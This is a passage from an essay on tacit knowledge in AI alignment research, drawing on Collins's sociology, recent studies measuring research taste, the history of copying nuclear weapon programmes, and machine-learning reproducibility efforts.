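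On this view, two people who improvise well at the same club need not have the same standard in their heads. They have gone on different evenings, and each has adapted to what made people smile or wince. Their habits are similar enough that neither looks foolish.

Turner's article appeared in a special issue of a philosophy journal about Collins's work. Collins, who had already defended the idea against earlier reviewers, replied to the contributors in *Refining the Tacit* (2013). There he compared the social to gravity as Newton understood it. Nobody could see or touch gravity, and it seemed to act mysteriously at a distance, but it had obvious consequences. Collins uses the social to explain other things and leaves it to some future genius to explain the social itself. In the chapter about Mr Data, he insists that a society is much more than the sum of the interactions between its parts.

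The comparison with gravity doesn't quite answer Turner. Newton's theory predicted the movements of the planets to a fraction of a degree, and no rival theory without gravity did as well. But Turner can use habits and corrections to explain the consequences Collins points to, such as a dancer going too far. Some evidence, such as the finding that articulability gaps grow with the number of judges, may favour a shared standard, but Turner could attribute that to similar training. His account assumes less, and the traffic and dancing examples don't rule it out.

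The dispute between Turner and Collins affects what to expect when people leave. A team of six might decide which transcripts count as evidence of scheming. On Turner's view, the team's knowledge is six sets of habits that overlap imperfectly. When one member leaves, her habits go with her, and the others may discover that they had always relied on her for a certain kind of case. On Collins's view, the standard belongs to the team and should survive her departure, much as a language survives the death of a speaker.

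Suppose five of the six leave at once. Turner would expect the last member to keep judging as before and to pass on similar habits to new colleagues. Collins would expect her to remember the old standard but to have nobody to tell her when a new kind of model called for a different one. She and her recruits would gradually develop a new standard, which might differ from the one the old team would have reached. If all six leave, then on both accounts whatever the team did not share with neighbouring groups is lost, even if the transcripts and verdicts remain.

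A team can test how much its members share a standard without settling the philosophical questions. Members could separately judge the same 50 borderline transcripts before discussing them. If they disagree much more than they expected, they share less of a standard than they thought, and losing one particular person could matter a great deal.

### Fluency without doing the work

Some people can follow and join a field's conversation without being able to do its work. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, calls this ability interactional expertise. Sociologists who study a science, including Collins himself, often acquire it. Scientists have it too. For example, a laser specialist on a large project may discuss the data analysis sensibly without being able to carry it out. Collins accepts that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members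 have, but he argues that an individual can learn the language without having that kind of body.

Collins tests the ability with an Imitation Game, a version of the Turing test played only by people. A practising expert questions a colleague and someone who has learned the field's language without practising in it, and tries to work out which is which. Collins has twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist during his 45 years in that community.

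Critics have argued that talk alone does not produce such fluency, and that physical closeness to the work matters more than Collins admits. In *A thousand words* (2016), he and his colleagues reply that physical closeness can't explain as much as these critics claim. Collins's own case can't settle the matter, because he spent decades both talking to the physicists and visiting their laboratories.

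Collins and Thorne also acknowledge that Collins, despite his fluency, lacks the apprenticeship in physics as a whole that the physicists used in deciding what to ignore. So a person can be fluent enough to pass as a member of a specialty and still be a worse judge than its members of what belongs in it.

In alignment, the people most likely to have interactional expertise are grant-makers, research managers, government staff who commission tests of models, and a few journalists. Researchers may also have it for one another's agendas. A theorist who has argued with interpretability researchers for years might predict their objections to a result without ever training an autoencoder. Such people could be especially useful where the field splits into several groups, because they can tell each group what the others would accept as evidence. Letting them decide alone which unfamiliar ideas deserve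 funding would be riskier, if Collins is right about what he lacks.

Collins and Thorne imagine placing a language model in a community of physicists so that it could learn from their conversation, as Collins did. They think it would need a structured introduction to physics and then to the specialty, in addition to large amounts of recorded speech. Alignment researchers do much more of their arguing in writing than physicists do, on public forums where they object to each other's results within days. Training on those exchanges gives a model more of the group's conversation than any model had in gravitational-wave physics, but it still leaves out the meetings and private messages in which a team decides that a result isn't worth answering.

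## Research taste: what has been stated and what has been measured

Research taste is the ability to choose promising problems, experiments and interpretations before the results are in. LessWrong's *Research Taste*, a short entry from 2025, defines it less exactly as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. A team uses it, for example, when deciding that a result isn't worth answering. Researchers often say taste is the one thing they can't teach, which makes it a hard case for anyone trying to write down a field's knowledge. They have still written plenty of advice about it, and in 2026 several groups tried to measure how much such advice leaves out.

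### What the written advice leaves open

The LessWrong entry lists Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) and a piece on how he selects projects. Lawrence Chan put his main rule in the title of a 2023 post, *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*. Paul Christiano, who works on theory, described his routine in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a way of training an AI system, looks for a plausible story in which it leads to a badly misaligned system, and starts again.

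Suppose a newcomer had planned three months of work on whether a model's written reasoning reveals why it gave an answer. Following Chan's rule, she instead tries the idea in one afternoon on a small open model with 50 questions. A colleague could pass on relational knowledge in one sentence by warning her that a tenth of the answers in that question set are wrong.

A researcher gets a weak effect from an afternoon's experiment and has to decide whether to spend another week on it. Her supervisor has watched dozens of weak first results grow or vanish, and has a feeling about which this one will do. That feeling is one person's trained judgement, which is relational if patient questioning could bring out the reasons and somatic if it couldn't. The researcher also needs to know whether a small model counts as "reality" for a question about large ones. That knowledge is collective, because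 it depends on what the field accepts.

Other advice divides in a similar way. The sorting below is an inference from Collins's definitions.

| Advice | What someone could simply tell a newcomer | What one person's practice supplies | What depends on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch reality early | Which cheap models and question sets are sound | Whether a weak first effect is worth another week | Whether a small model counts as reality |
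| Look for a plausible story of failure | The stories that others have already found | A sense of where a proposal is likely to break | How far-fetched a story can be and still count |
| Try a prompt before training a model (a common tip) | What each option costs | When to stop rewording the prompt | Whether reviewers will accept a result from prompting alone |

Each rule contains a word such as "soon" or "plausible" that the reader has to interpret. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* cites research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

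### Measuring what stated criteria miss

In that paper, from October 2026, Alexander Spangher and colleagues measured how far stated criteria can capture people's judgement. They collected 317 million existing judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. These included decisions by gatekeepers, such as a conference accepting a paper, selections by experts, such as prizes, and the combined choices of a community, which for academic papers meant citations. They used these judgements to build 42 tasks, each requiring a model to predict from a text whether people favoured it.

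They compared three kinds of predictor:

- The first uses only programs, which can check, for example, whether a code change makes a failing test pass.
- The second adds criteria stated in words, such as whether a paper compares its method with appropriate baselines. A language model reads each text and scores it on every criterion.
- The third is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained directly on the texts and the verdicts. It also receives the scores on the stated criteria.

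They scored each predictor by its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5. The articulability gap is the trained model's lead over the stated criteria:

gap = AUC(trained) − AUC(stated)

The share of the predictable preference that the stated criteria capture is:

share = (AUC(stated) − 0.5) / (AUC(trained) − 0.5)

In predicting upvotes on short stories on Reddit, the stated criteria score 0.665 and the trained model scores 0.792, a gap of 0.127. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria capture about 57% (0.165 / 0.292) of what the trained model can predict.

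A sceptic might think that nobody had come up with the right criteria. Spangher and colleagues used four automatic methods to find them, and then estimated how much more searching could add. Their technique resembles one that ecologists use to count animals. If nearly every animal in the latest trap already has a tag, few untagged ones are left. The estimate is:

remaining value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

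G is the improvement from the last round of criteria, and μ is the proportion of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round raised the AUC by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, further rounds should add no more than 0.001. On the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668. The estimate assumes that the search finds the most useful criteria first, so it could be too low if the search has missed a rare but very useful one.

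The opposite worry is that the trained model relies on cues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day a story was posted. After Spangher and colleagues searched for such cues and corrected for them, the stated criteria still did not explain 34% to 43% of the predictable preference on the Reddit stories.

### Why peer review has such a large gap

Stated criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks varied a good deal, and in some coding and mathematics tasks the criteria missed more than a quarter of the predictable preference. In humour, criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of what the trained model could predict about upvotes for jokes, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into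 words. Programs did much worse at humour.

Academic peer review is the closest of these fields to research taste, and shares the largest gap with creative writing. The stated criteria captured 64% of what the trained model could predict about paper prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. When the trained model and the criteria favoured different papers from the same group, the trained model matched people's choice 4.4 times as often as the criteria did for citations and 2.1 times as often for acceptance.

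To find out what the criteria were missing, two people compared 50 large-gap texts from each task with small-gap texts. In 62% of cases they pointed to something within the text, usually clear writing or a twist, and in 22% to how it compared with other texts, usually its novelty. "The idea should be novel" is an easy criterion to state, but applying it requires knowing what the field has already done. The trained model has at least seen thousands of the field's papers, so the part of the gap related to novelty may come from knowing the literature more than from belonging to the group.

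Gaps were also larger where more people took part in each judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues consider this consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. The evidence is modest, since the correlation leaves about four-fifths of the variation in ranks unexplained. Peer review fits the pattern poorly, because only a handful of people decide whether to accept a paper. Spangher and colleagues suggest that small, insular communities set its standards and that newcomers learn them by taking part. This explanation is closer to Collins's account than the number of judges is, but they did not test it directly.

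They decline to call the gaps tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, such as missing criteria and weak judges, but this doesn't establish that what remains is what Polanyi and Collins described. Their caution is justified, because a gap depends on who reads the criteria. A language model may get less from the word "novel" than an experienced reviewer would. A stronger trained model might also predict more, which would widen the gap without any change in what people know.

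The gap still matters to a developer who trains a model against written criteria. In a further test, Spangher and colleagues had language models write many responses to the same prompts and compared how the two predictors ranked them. The trained model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked response was only at about the 60th percentile of the trained model's. Choosing by unstated judgement seems to satisfy most of the criteria too, whereas choosing by the criteria loses more of what the unstated judgement captures.

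### Choosing between alignment proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of taste in alignment. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

The pairs come from 135 proposals that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote in answer to 45 questions based largely on real projects. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test included a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. The human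 figure of 77% is how often scores from researchers outside that discussion favored the same proposal.

With only 92 pairs, luck matters a great deal. The standard error for a model that guesses is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 percentage points, so a coin would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5 is right at the edge of that range. Baig and colleagues also tested 19 models, and the best of 19 independent coins would be expected to score almost 60%. The models aren't independent, and many pairs share a proposal, so this calculation is rough. But the headline score is weak evidence that any model did better than guessing.

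The evidence is stronger for the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Fable 5 scored 69% on these, more than three standard errors above chance. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, the model got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to pick the one that answered it more directly, although their instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, so some of the failure came from sticking too closely to the question.

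The other 18 models all scored within two standard errors of chance, the lowest at 41%. Fable 5 scored 48% at a low reasoning-effort setting and 60% at the highest.

Before any discussion, the human researchers agreed with those outside their pair only 53% of the time, and afterwards the overall figure was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about, and 83% when the scores also differed by at least two points. These researchers could apparently recognise a large difference in quality, but for most pairs of proposals, either they had no common standard or the proposals were too similar for a common standard to show. Opus 4.6 may have contributed to this, because it had already filtered out proposals that it rated poorly. The remaining differences would tend to be ones that such a model can't easily detect, which would also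 make the test harder for other models.

In the comments on the *TASTE* post, one reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. The reply was that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their judgements. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

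Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a language model to classify the reasons for disagreement. Their figures give a rough breakdown of taste, but the last column is an inference from Collins's definitions.

| Reason for disagreement | Share | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Nothing tacit |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Relational knowledge, which the proposal could have stated |
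| It was unclear how far proposals answered the question | 5% | Relational knowledge about the task |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Explicit knowledge |
| They had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Mostly individual judgement |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | A shared standard |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unclear |

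The first four reasons account for 37% of the disagreements, and a clearer text or a sentence from a colleague could have resolved most of these. Disagreements that come from different expectations are harder to resolve in conversation, though an experiment might settle some. Only the 21% about weights looks clearly collective, and even there alignment researchers may lack a shared standard rather than have one they can't express.

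### Questions, designs and what a community does next

Other tests separate choosing a question from designing a study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts at designing experiments for a given problem, and the best system outperformed the experts.

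The results of *IdeaTaste* (2026) seem to support the opposite conclusion. Six language models read the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with papers published in those areas in 2026. The models often proposed the tasks and general methods that researchers took up, but rarely the concrete approaches.

The two results may not conflict, because a model could propose a better design than anyone in the field chose and get no credit for it in *IdeaTaste*. But that can't be the whole explanation, because expert ratings show no sign of good ideas that the field had overlooked. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from models rated the models' work furthest behind on its chance of success, and the proposals least like any human paper did worst.

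How a test measures good taste also matters. *TastyBench* used how quickly a paper gains citations, and found leading models quite bad at predicting this. It also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure, since a paper can be cited for being useful, fashionable or wrong.

### Learning taste from journals

A model might learn a community's standards from the community's past decisions, even if those standards are hard to write as criteria. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tried this in eight fields. They turned published articles into short pitches that kept the research question and the theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Experts had sorted each field's journals into four tiers, and the model had to guess from each pitch which tier the article's journal was in.

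In management research, they trained models on 4,479 pitches and tested them on 120 others. Guessing would score 25%, and 11 leading models without this training averaged 31.1%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties. The best trained model, which had only 4 billion parameters, scored 59.2%. In the other fields, the best scores ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Training cost about $10 per field for one of the three models they used throughout. In management, training a model to reason step by step before answering worked less well than training it directly on the verdicts.

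Gong and colleagues describe this kind of judgement as a standard case of collective tacit knowledge. Individual reviewers agree only slightly more than they would by chance, yet the journals of a field form a fairly stable hierarchy. In the study's own panels, agreement beyond chance was between 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the trained models agreed with one another at 0.50 to 0.60.

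But a stable hierarchy doesn't require a group that knows something its members don't. Suppose each reviewer makes the right decision 55% of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them will agree only slightly more often than chance, but a majority of 101 such reviewers will be right about 84% of the time. Turner could accept everything in the study and describe the hierarchy as the average of many overlapping individual habits over decades.

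The comparison also put the editors at a disadvantage. They had to judge pitches without methods or results, which is not how they normally work, and they didn't have thousands of labelled examples to practise on. Each article's tier is also just the tier of the journal that published it, so a model could do well by learning which topics and theories top journals tend to publish, without learning which ideas are good. Gong and colleagues argue against the simplest version of this worry by showing that different models do well or badly in the same fields. But several models could also pick up the same superficial cue.

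### Advice the experts did not give

A trained evaluator gives a newcomer verdicts without explanations. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to turn expert behaviour into written advice. They used 700 online mathematics lessons for young children, each ending with a child's mistake. Each lesson came with the reply a novice tutor had given and the reply an expert would have given. They gave examples of these to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow.

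People with no experience of tutoring mathematics then responded to five mistakes themselves. Beforehand, some read the steps that GPT-4o had drawn from the lessons, others read a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors, and others received no advice. Each group had 85 to 99 people. Those who read GPT-4o's steps came closer to the experts' scores than those who read the interview-based method. GPT-4o's steps were especially good at capturing how experts spoke to the child, as opposed to what they explained.

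GPT-4o both wrote the advice and scored the replies, so it might have favoured its own style. As a check, eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies for usefulness, warmth and how human they sounded. The tutors agreed well on overall quality but less well on how human the replies sounded. Responding kindly to a child's multiplication mistake is also much simpler than choosing a research problem.

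Even so, unlike the trained evaluators, this result offers advice in plain words that a newcomer can learn from without meeting the experts. The experts had evidently been relying on habits they could have described but hadn't noticed, which makes much of this knowledge relational. Cho and colleagues see their result as confirming that people know more than they can tell, but it does so only in the weaker of the two senses Thornton distinguished, because someone else could put the knowledge into words.

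An alignment team could try the same thing with its own records. It would need the projects a good supervisor turned down as well as those she approved, and ideally her comments on drafts. Using a model, the team might find, for example, that she nearly always rejects a plan with no result expected in the first two weeks. She could then confirm the rule or explain the exceptions. The rule would help newcomers even if it matched only a third of her decisions.

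### Does a trained model refute Collins?

The evaluator for management research applies a group's unstated standards. It looks like something Collins thought nobody could foresee building. In his terms, it makes the group's judgement explicit by mechanisation, as the classifier for evasive answers did.

Someone defending Collins could reply that the group did the judging. Editors accepted and rejected papers for decades, the journals preserved their decisions, and the model learned the pattern. Gong and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe taste as "always being deposited in the institutional record". The reply would also fit Collins and Thorne's view that the intelligence is in the humans.

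The reply is right about where the verdicts came from, but human newcomers also learn from other people's verdicts. A doctoral student who has read hundreds of accepted papers and a few dozen rejections, and can now judge a new one, has learned the field's standard. It would be odd to deny that a model has learned it too, only because it learned from the same decisions. All the test articles appeared after June 2025 and none was in the training set, so the model was not just looking up answers. These studies therefore count against the idea that only a group's participants can apply its settled standards. Collins had already given up much of that idea by 2024.

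They don't test what happens when the standard changes. Suppose a developer had trained an evaluator on alignment researchers' verdicts up to mid-2024, when the leading laboratories were training ever larger sparse autoencoders. It would probably have rated a proposal for an even larger one highly. After Google DeepMind's team turned away from such work in March 2025, the evaluator would have kept recommending such proposals until someone retrained it.

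A researcher who had spent the same months on a remote island would make the same mistake, so being out of date doesn't distinguish models from people. The researchers who changed the standard ran an experiment, decided that it mattered more than the method's earlier promise, and persuaded some of their colleagues. To answer Collins completely, a model would similarly have to judge that an accepted kind of work was no longer worth doing before the published record showed this, and people in the field would have to change their plans because they found its reasons good. These studies don't rule that out. *IdeaTaste* comes closest to testing whether models can make such a judgment, since its models had to anticipate work that nobody had published yet. They mostly missed the concrete approaches, but a human researcher given the same literature might have missed them too.

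Alignment is also a poor field in which to learn taste from records. It has no long-established hierarchy of journals, and many verdicts are in private messages or unexplained funding decisions. In management research, later studies can show that a paper was wrong, but some of the most important claims in alignment are about systems that nobody has built yet. A prize for an alignment paper records that other researchers admired it, so a model trained on such prizes would learn what those researchers admire, including any mistake they all share.

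## How to tell whether a field depends on its tacit knowledge

Every field contains tacit knowledge, so finding some in alignment research doesn't show that the research depends on it. Most alignment researchers can presumably touch-type, for example, but if they all lost this somatic skill, they would type slowly for a few weeks and their research would continue.

### Take away the people

Suppose that everyone who worked on a line of research leaves, and that their papers, code, data and model weights remain. The same number of competent newcomers take over with the same budget. They know the general techniques but have never met the old team. The test of dependence is how well they can do three things:

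- repeat the old results
- extend the work, for instance to a new model
- judge whether a new result is sound and worth having.

A field depends on its tacit knowledge if newcomers fail at a task, or if they succeed only with far more effort than the old team would have needed. They may manage one task and not another. For example, the newcomer who downloaded an alignment paper could rerun its code but struggled to judge a similar result from a second group.

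A test of whether a field depends on its tacit knowledge has to compare groups with the same number of researchers, because people who leave take their labour with them as well as their knowledge. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how the Nazi dismissal of scientists and the bombing of the Second World War affected German science. Losing 10% of scientists cut output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted. Losing 10% of physical capital cut it by 0.05, and output recovered. People evidently mattered more than buildings, but the dismissed scientists also took away their working hours, contacts and reputations, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the damage came from lost tacit knowledge.

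Software engineers describe the same concern with the truck factor, which *Myth* (2024) explains as the number of developers who would have to stop contributing, or get hit by a truck, before a project was at risk of dying. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) found that even popular open-source projects, whose code anyone can take over, may fail to attract new contributors after their key developers leave. It suggests that taking over requires time, skill and familiarity with the subject. Nobody wanting the job may also explain these failures, so the best evidence of dependence on tacit knowledge comes from cases where successors tried hard to take over.

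### Copying the bomb

Nuclear weapons provide several such cases, because governments spent heavily on repeating earlier work, and the people who had done that work mostly would not help them. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used three kinds of evidence to examine this history in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

The founders of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos thought the physics was largely settled and the rest would be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote in 1942 that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated.

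MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer programs had not replaced judgement, and that a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had given up writing a classified textbook because the subject was "too dynamic". Many designers had a motive to say this, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and could argue that only tests kept their judgement sound. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

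The third kind of evidence is the record of later programmes. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a diagram and a detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that they "had to do all the same calculations and experiments".

Besides documents, Britain had over twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They helped write a manual from memory that was supposed to save repeating the American work. The British bomb still took five years and differed from the one they had set out to copy. According to US officials, China later gave Pakistan a proven design, and Pakistan needed several years to make use of it.

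MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that each country had to reinvent a good part of what it was trying to copy. They argued that if everyone stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for about two generations, the ability to do so could be lost even if the documents survived. They called this "uninvention". Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, institutions and public meaning.

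The length of these programmes is a poor measure of how much tacit knowledge was missing. Each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, usually a far larger job than design, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. They are also cautious because later teams knew a bomb was possible, could learn related skills from the civil nuclear industry, and might have managed with something cruder. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they acknowledge that South Africa took some short cuts of this kind.

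As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign programme's first nuclear test also worked, even though several programmes had little contact with anyone who had built a bomb before. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, Dennis concludes more modestly that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but makes early failures more common, raises the cost and causes delay.

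Dennis's best example of early failure is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 with access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Its first two tests fizzled, and the first left the test tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos's designs, so its failures are better evidence about extending a piece of work than about repeating it. The Soviet team stayed close to a design that had already worked, and its first test succeeded.

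Successors can also learn from people in neighbouring fields. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of the work. They sent their own scientists to train in foreign laboratories, often under civil programmes, and brought them home. They had to work out the rest themselves. Iranian engineers lost a number of centrifuges, and probably weeks of work, before they discovered that their assembly technicians were making a small mistake. Someone with experience could have warned them in a sentence, so the knowledge they lacked was relational.

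### When nobody could check

Most of this history concerns repeating and extending, but the three-year pause in American nuclear testing that began in 1958 is better evidence about judging. Designers went on working with computer programs but could not compare the results with an explosion, and some senior staff left. One interviewee told MacKenzie and Spinardi that "young folks really believe [the calculations] if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

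The test ban may have caused the mistake more than the departures did, since the remaining veterans could not check their calculations either. Still, nobody seems to have felt less able to judge during the ban, and confidence rose. A group that has lost its judgement may therefore report that it is doing well, so anyone assessing its dependence on former members needs a check from outside the group.

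### Three physicists and a library

The best-known evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi is Livermore's Nth Country Experiment. In 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them the next year, and Pipkorn later left. Officials wanted to know how easily an additional, unspecified country (the "Nth") could get the bomb.

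According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published declassified papers from the project, the physicists had to avoid classified information and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. They finished a design on paper after about three person-years of work, and James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

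Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubted that the physicists had succeeded. In the uncensored part of its own critique, the laboratory called their confidence in the expected result unwarranted. Wellerstein also pointed out that designing a bomb on paper is very different from building one. Papers released since then somewhat strengthen the case that the physicists succeeded. Frank called the experiment a success when he introduced their official briefings, and the State Department described the design as workable in a notice. The technical findings that could settle the matter are still secret.

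Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) goes too far in concluding that access to nuclear material, not scientific know-how, limited a country's chances of building a bomb. The physicists never had to make anything, and Frank thought that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had help from people with the experience that the experiment was supposed to exclude. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A team on its own would have had to carry out the tests and interpret the results.

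The experiment nevertheless counts against the view that lost tacit knowledge is gone for good. The Soviet and British teams had detailed records and still repeated much of the original work. Dobson and his colleagues had no such records, yet they reinvented at least a plausible design from general physics and the knowledge that a bomb could be built. MacKenzie and Spinardi could accept both findings, since they claimed only that successors would have to reinvent the bomb. The disagreement is mainly about how much work reinvention takes, which appears to have been fairly little for a design on paper and a lot for a working weapon.

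### The weakest step

Adding up a field's tacit knowledge would not reveal the price either, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that repeating a result takes five steps. Without the original team, a newcomer gets each of four steps right with probability 0.9 and the remaining one with probability 0.2. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chance of getting all five right is

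0.9⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

or 13%. Making the four easy steps certain would raise this only to 20%. Raising the hard step to 0.9 and leaving the others alone would raise it to 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Two fields could contain equal amounts of tacit knowledge and differ greatly in how well they survive a change of staff. In one field, the easy steps might rely on many skills that nobody could write down but that any good programmer already has, while the hard step might need a single setting that someone forgot to mention in the paper. Nearly all the tacit knowledge would then be in steps that newcomers can manage anyway, and adding one line of text would remove most of the dependence. In the other field, the hard step might be a judgement that takes years to learn.

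Real steps are seldom independent. A newcomer who is careful at one will probably be careful at the others, which would raise the chance of success above 13%. It still couldn't exceed 20%, because nobody can finish without completing the hard step.

### What changes when the work is software

Alignment researchers who lose their colleagues are better placed than bomb designers in several ways. For example, they can copy a model's weights exactly, while weapons makers could never produce two identical parts and needed experienced people to decide whether the differences mattered.

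Code also preserves details that authors forget to mention. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5% of them, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). A newcomer with the code should be able to reproduce more of them. But *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) argues that results people can obtain only with the original code and data are at best ineffective science. A newcomer may be able to rerun a script without being able to do the same work for a different model.

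Repeating experiments has also become very cheap. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to check papers from a major machine-learning conference using coding agents, and offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12% (266 papers).

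An attempt to reproduce a result can fail for reasons other than missing tacit knowledge. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026), an AI agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. It failed to reproduce 85, but for 68 of these it identified nothing to ask the authors for. Private data and experiments that take too long to run are common obstacles to such checks. Human reviewers approved 20 queries about ten papers. The authors replied with explanations, extra materials and corrected code, and the reviewers closed every query, although some results remained unconfirmed. If the authors had been unavailable, newcomers would have had to work these points out alone. Because the authors could settle them in writing, most were probably relational knowledge or plain mistakes.

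Cheap experiments help most with knowledge of this kind. If the newcomer in the invented example can try the hard step ten times, with a fresh 0.2 chance each time, the chance that at least one attempt works is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

and the chance of completing all five steps rises from 13% to about 59%. Ten cheap attempts do nearly as much good as a colleague who could have raised the hard step to 0.9. This is roughly how interpretability researchers dealt with dead features in sparse autoencoders, trying one remedy after another over a few months. Somatic knowledge benefits too, since a newcomer who can run hundreds of small experiments gets plenty of practice at reading training curves. Concealed knowledge benefits much less. Nobody can copy weights that a company has not released, and $20 won't pay for repeating the training of a leading model.

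The calculation also assumes that the newcomer can tell which of the ten attempts worked. She can when a program crashes or a feature dies. But to judge whether an experiment shows that a model is scheming, she needs the field's standards for success, and without them more attempts only give her more results to be unsure about. Independent teams in the ICML project reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and somebody still has to decide which results to believe.

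In this respect alignment researchers are worse off than the bomb designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that designers seldom disputed whether a test had failed, though they often argued about why. Alignment has no equivalent test of whether an AI system has the aims its developers intended, and its researchers disagree about what would count as one. Newcomers who inherited all the field's code could learn to repeat its experiments quickly and reliably, yet gradually come to interpret the results differently from their predecessors. They might still be as confident as the weapons staff were during the pause in testing.

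## Which kinds experimental alignment agendas depend on

Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight or post-training who had only a team's records could probably rerun much of the published work within weeks. They would get stuck later, at a different point in each agenda. None of the studies below was designed to look for tacit knowledge, so the verdicts and classifications are inferences from Collins's definitions.

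### Interpretability: when is an explanation correct?

A researcher who wants to explain how a model does something usually works through five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.
2. Search for the parts of the model that seem to produce it. Researchers call a set of such parts, with the connections between them, a circuit.
3. Test the explanation by switching those parts off or altering them.
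4. Compare the result with what simpler methods achieve.
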